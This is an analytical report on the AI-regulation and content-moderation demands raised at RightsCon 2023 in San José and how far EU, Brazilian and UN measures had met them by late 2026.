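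Large platforms can't have people read every post, so they use classifiers. Staff or contractors label a set of posts as acceptable or not, and a model learns which features go with each label. It then scores each new post, and the platform removes or hides posts above a chosen threshold. The model's accuracy depends heavily on whether the labelled examples resemble what people write. Arabic has a standard form for news and official documents, but on social networks people mostly use one of more than 25 spoken dialects. A word that is harmless in one dialect may be an insult in another, and a model that has seen little of a dialect can miss a joke, a quotation or a report of violence.

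Quiroz's claim that the systems simply censor every post they misunderstand is probably too strong. A classifier scores a post it misinterprets like any other, and the score may be too high or too low. So when classifiers handle a dialect poorly, platforms should end up both removing lawful posts and leaving up real threats. Both errors harm the same people, though only the removal of lawful posts is censorship.

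Hivos demanded transparency about the algorithms and the databases that platforms use to improve them. To be useful, error rates would have to cover each dialect separately, because a single figure for Arabic could hide large differences. If a system was wrong about 35 per cent of posts in a dialect that supplies a tenth of Arabic posts, and fewer than 2 per cent of the rest, its overall error rate could still be 5 per cent.

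To get a deleted post restored, a user needs to be told about the removal and to have an appeal heard by someone who knows the dialect, which disclosure alone would not provide. A coalition that includes Access Now had already asked for much of this in the Santa Clara Principles, which are standards for content moderation. The EFF, a digital rights group in San Francisco, summarises them as covering transparency, due process and "cultural competence".

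In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. It said it would reserve automatic scanning for serious violations such as terrorism and wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones. That should spare many ordinary posts, but it offers less protection to Arabic speakers who write about armed groups, because a system that misreads their dialect can still mistake news or criticism for support.

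### The San José Principles

One session, "Developing the San José Principles on content recommendation", was meant to produce its own text. Mozilla's preview lists it as an in-person meeting on 6 June with Mozilla policy researcher Maximilian Gahntz. The title suggests a companion to the Santa Clara Principles, which deal mainly with what platforms do to posts that break their rules. The new principles would cover recommendation systems, which decide which of the remaining posts people see.

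In a paper announced six months before the summit, Mozilla (2022) argued that the debate had focused on moderation and neglected amplification, one of the root causes of harm. It asked YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and Twitter to disclose how their recommendation systems work and to give users real control over their feeds. The San José draft may have contained similar demands, but no published version has been found, and it is unclear whether the participants agreed on one.

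Another set of principles connected to San José can cause confusion. On 5 and 6 June, alongside RightsCon, the Project Liberty Institute and Aspen Digital held three consultations in the city for an initiative on ethical principles for responsible technology. According to Project Liberty's *New Global Initiative for “Ethical Principles for Responsible Technology” Launched* (2023), the initiative was meant to guide people who develop technology in general and did not focus on content recommendation.

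## Demands for AI regulation and what became of them

RightsCon has no power to make rules, and no government has to act on what its officials hear there. If the summit affected AI policy, it did so through the people involved. Independent experts can put demands on record there, and officials can take arguments back to their ministries. Researchers can turn demands into standards and rank companies against them, and coalitions can keep campaigning after the summit ends.

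### The UN experts' statement

On 2 June 2023, three days before the summit opened, a group of experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published a statement on new technologies. They included Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism. Special rapporteurs are unpaid, independent experts who report to the Council on a theme or a country and can write to governments but cannot give them orders. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) released the statement as *New and emerging technologies need urgent oversight and robust transparency* (2023), which describes the experts as speaking "ahead of the RightsCon summit". Access Now later listed it among the statements released "at the summit" and called such statements a yearly RightsCon tradition since 2019. The experts may have timed the statement for the summit, but the debates in San José could not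 have shaped the text because they had not yet begun.

The experts' main worry about generative AI was the mass production of fake content that spreads disinformation and hate speech. According to UN News' *Regulation essential to curb AI for surveillance, disinformation*, they also objected that a small group of powerful businesses and investors was driving its development. These companies faced no adequate requirement to consult affected communities or to carry out human rights due diligence, in which a company finds, prevents and remedies harm its products do to people's rights.

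They wanted regulation that would alert people to synthetic media and inform the public about training data and models. They called for "urgent and strict regulatory red lines" for software that claims to recognise a person's emotions or gender. Where no regulation could protect human rights, they wanted the technology avoided altogether. They also urged aid organisations and states not to collect sensitive biometric data in humanitarian crises until they understood the consequences.

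### Governments and campaigners at the summit

The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinates on human rights online, was the most direct channel from RightsCon to a government. Germany and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) co-chair its task force on AI, which held a panel on the morning of 8 June. Two of the five panellists, Felix Kroll and Nicole Manger, worked for the German foreign ministry.

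According to a summary published by the Freedom Online Coalition, the panellists were concerned about governments that use facial recognition to track human rights defenders and stifle dissent, and about deepfakes that undermine elections. They thought voluntary ethics codes were essential but poorly implemented. They also wanted campaigners to share the results of court cases over misuse of AI so that people elsewhere could build on them.

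The panel concluded that a UN special rapporteur on AI would help raise awareness of these problems and dispel misinformation about the technology. It was more cautious about labelling, which it considered an important step "if technically feasible". UN News reports no such condition in the experts' demand. The panel had good reason to be cautious about hidden watermarks, because people can easily remove them. The condition makes less sense for visible labels, since a political party can add a caption to an AI-made video without any new technology.

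At a US-led panel the day before, speakers had warned of "function creep", in which technology bought for one purpose is later used for another. They also called for more transparency in AI development.

Other sessions left less of a record, and it is unclear what participants in the two UCLA roundtables on AI regulation proposed or whether they agreed on anything. The campaign Stop Killer Robots ran an hour-long online workshop on 7 June about what rules for civilian AI could teach governments about military AI. Its researchers Sai Bourothu, Catherine Connolly and Gugu Dube asked participants how policymakers could keep someone accountable when a weapon selects its own targets. The campaign also told people at the summit that 90 states now supported negotiating a treaty on such weapons, although UN talks were deadlocked. Some attendees had not known that anyone was developing these weapons.

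### Standards for companies

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), which scores technology companies on their human rights policies, published draft standards for generative AI the same month. Its announcement, *Introducing RDR's Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* by Rogoff, Crabbe-Field and Nabors, does not mention RightsCon.

RDR placed the main responsibility on the company whose service people use, even if another company built the underlying model. Microsoft's Bing, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so under the draft Microsoft would have to investigate that model, pass on what OpenAI disclosed about it, and help users who wanted their personal data removed. This spares users from dealing with a company they may never have heard of, but it works only if the model's developer cooperates.

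The standards would also require a company to:

- tell users that they are dealing with a machine and how far they can rely on its output
- explain any additional training and how it obtained consent from the people whose data it used
- disclose how the service makes money, and whether it steers users towards purchases or particular websites
- commission outside audits for bias and security
- report how often the system refuses a request, much as social networks report how many posts they remove.

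The hardest item was the removal of personal data, because a developer may have to retrain a large model to erase one person's influence on it. RDR proposed that the developer collect removal requests, leave the data out of the next version and eventually retire the old one. It planned to turn the standards into a scorecard by late 2023, but it also wanted legislation because it doubted that enough companies would adopt the standards voluntarily.

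Amnesty International also called on AI companies that June to carry out human rights due diligence. The Amnesty statement that Access Now connects with RightsCon was a separate call for all states to ban highly invasive spyware.

### The European and Brazilian texts

Four demands from June 2023 are specific enough to trace to the end of 2026: labelling of synthetic media, disclosure of training data, limits on emotion recognition and biometric surveillance, and a special rapporteur on AI. The main test for the first three is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the main effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

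Brazil has the most closely watched AI bill in Latin America. The president of its Senate introduced the bill in May 2023, a month before the summit, and the Senate passed it in December 2024. The Senate's version would require an identifier in synthetic content and a public summary of the copyrighted material used in training. It would also restrict live facial recognition in public places and classify emotion recognition as high-risk. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025, and its progress in 2026, an election year, is unclear.

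### Labelling of synthetic media: partly met

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required companies that supply generative systems to mark the output so that software can detect it, as far as this is technically feasible. Organisations that publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The July amendment gave companies with generators already on the market a few more months to add the marks, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rule works. The Act also leaves a large gap, because people who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to disclose anything.

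The EU amendment went beyond labelling for one kind of synthetic media and set a ban, from 2 December 2026, on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. A label would do little to help someone whose classmates are sharing such a picture.

China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025. The UN Human Rights Council has only encouraged labelling. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* quotes a resolution on disinformation that recommends watermarks or labels "where technically feasible and appropriate". The panel in San José had attached much the same condition.

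### Disclosure of training data: partly met

Under the AI Act, anyone who releases a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and, for material copied from the web, list the domains that supplied the most content.

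Many people want to know more than this. An illustrator may learn that a developer copied a large image-sharing site, but not whether the developer used a particular drawing. If the drawings appeared only on a small personal site, the summary may not mention that site. RDR's draft would have gone further on personal data by requiring companies to explain how they had obtained consent.

### Emotion recognition and biometric surveillance: partly met

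Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not use software to score how cheerful its staff sound, but it may still analyse customers' voices if it tells them. The stricter duties for such high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027. The European Parliament also wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing and border control, but national governments did not agree.

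The experts had mentioned gender recognition in the same sentence as emotion recognition. The Act bans using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, but gender is not among them.

The Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack, and it normally requires prior authorisation. The conditions for searching recorded footage are looser. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. This exempts the weapons discussed in the Stop Killer Robots workshop and some of the surveillance that worried the UN experts, who had complained that governments often use national security as a pretext for spying on journalists and activists.

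The Freedom Online Coalition's panel was most alarmed by authoritarian governments, which EU law does not bind. Only UN resolutions apply to them. In 2024 the General Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", as IISD reported. This principle is so broad that a government that denies breaking human rights law can claim to follow it. ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, welcomed similar language in a Human Rights Council resolution on privacy in the autumn of 2023, but argued that emotion recognition can never meet the legal tests and that later resolutions should go further.

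### A special rapporteur on AI: not met

The UN Human Rights Council had an early opportunity to act on the panel's proposal when it adopted resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, on 14 July 2023, five weeks after the summit. Brazil was among the six states behind it. SpaceDaily reported that the Council called for "adequate explainability" of decisions made with AI and for the use of data in line with human rights law. The resolution passed by consensus, although China and India dissociated themselves from it.

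The UN Human Rights Council asked for more reports instead of appointing a rapporteur. One, due in 2024, was to map the UN's existing human rights work on AI and identify gaps. Another, due in 2025, was to examine how technology companies apply the UN's principles on business and human rights, according to ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society*. The Council adopted a successor resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote.

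Since then UN bodies have taken up AI more directly. The General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities every year, and a Global Dialogue where states and others discuss cooperation, according to CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*. In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes human rights due diligence as the report's central concept. That September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments to agree on "red lines" and independent checks of AI safety, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

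On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI. Yuval Shany, a law professor, analyses it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* Thirteen states sponsored the resolution, and its preamble calls for due diligence, transparency and human oversight. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, credits Bangladesh and other Global South states with leading it, and notes that they insisted a few actors should not control the technology. The UN experts had raised the same concern in 2023.

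There is no sign that the Council created a rapporteur on AI, which would have been the most newsworthy part of such a resolution. Civil society organisations also regretted that it did too little about AI-enabled surveillance and its effect on freedom of assembly. Their joint assessment, ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), reports that the UN's financial crisis had already cut reporting and resources for about one in four of its thematic expert mandates, a likely reason for states to hesitate to add another.

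A rapporteur on AI might also duplicate existing work, since experts with other mandates can already speak on the subject, as they did in the June 2023 statement. In 2025 a UN working group on business reported that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding AI laws. It found these laws fragmented, with broad exceptions and little input from the Global South, according to ReliefWeb. But these experts have other subjects to cover, and the scientific panel's job is to assess evidence. A dedicated rapporteur could spend a whole term pressing individual governments about AI.

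### Did the summit cause any of this?

Lawmakers partly met three of the demands, but the timing suggests that the 2023 summit did not play a large role. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, already contained a duty to disclose deepfakes and limits on live facial recognition by police. By May 2023, committees of the European Parliament had added a requirement to summarize copyrighted training data and a ban on some emotion recognition. In June, the full Parliament endorsed a text that had been almost finished when the summit began.

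The timing of resolution 53/29 is just as misleading, because the Council had already passed resolutions on new technologies in 2019 and 2021, and Global Partners Digital (2023) describes the 2023 text as a renewal. Before the 2023 session, ARTICLE 19 named the six sponsoring states, expected them to focus on AI, and announced that it would press for bans on technology that cannot comply with human rights law. It attributed that idea to earlier recommendations by the UN human rights chief. The similar wording that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 therefore has an origin outside the summit.

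Access Now's outcomes report lists no coalition devoted to AI. The closest is the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which aimed to stop large platforms from harming the 2024 elections. The group Digital Action launched it at a session on those elections. None of the four problem-solving projects that Access Now hosted that year was mainly about AI either. They dealt with internet shutdowns, the accounts of arrested activists, digital identity and digital authoritarianism. Access Now describes its list of coalitions as "just a few" of those launched, but it would probably have included a major one on AI.

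Access Now replies in the same report that work begun at RightsCon takes months or years to produce results. Earlier editions partly support this. The problem-solving format, which began in 2019, helped create #BanBS, a campaign against biometric surveillance. ECNL's *Give a smile, get a smile!* (2021) describes a session that year with the UN human rights office on emotion recognition in the workplace, one of the two settings where the EU later banned it. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* says digital rights organisations campaigned for six years before the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, both adopted in 2024. That campaigning would have begun in 2018, when human rights groups launched the Toronto Declaration on discrimination by machine learning systems at RightsCon.

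These examples are consistent with slow influence but don't prove it. The organisations that met at RightsCon also lobbied in Brussels and Geneva year-round, and might have won the same concessions without the summit. The claim of slow influence is also hard to disprove, because supporters could count almost any later law as a delayed result.

The panel's request for a rapporteur is a better test because it was specific and only the Human Rights Council could grant it. Two German officials took part in the discussion, and Germany helped lead the Council's privacy resolution a few months later, so it had the contacts and the opportunity to pursue the idea. The post still does not exist after three years.
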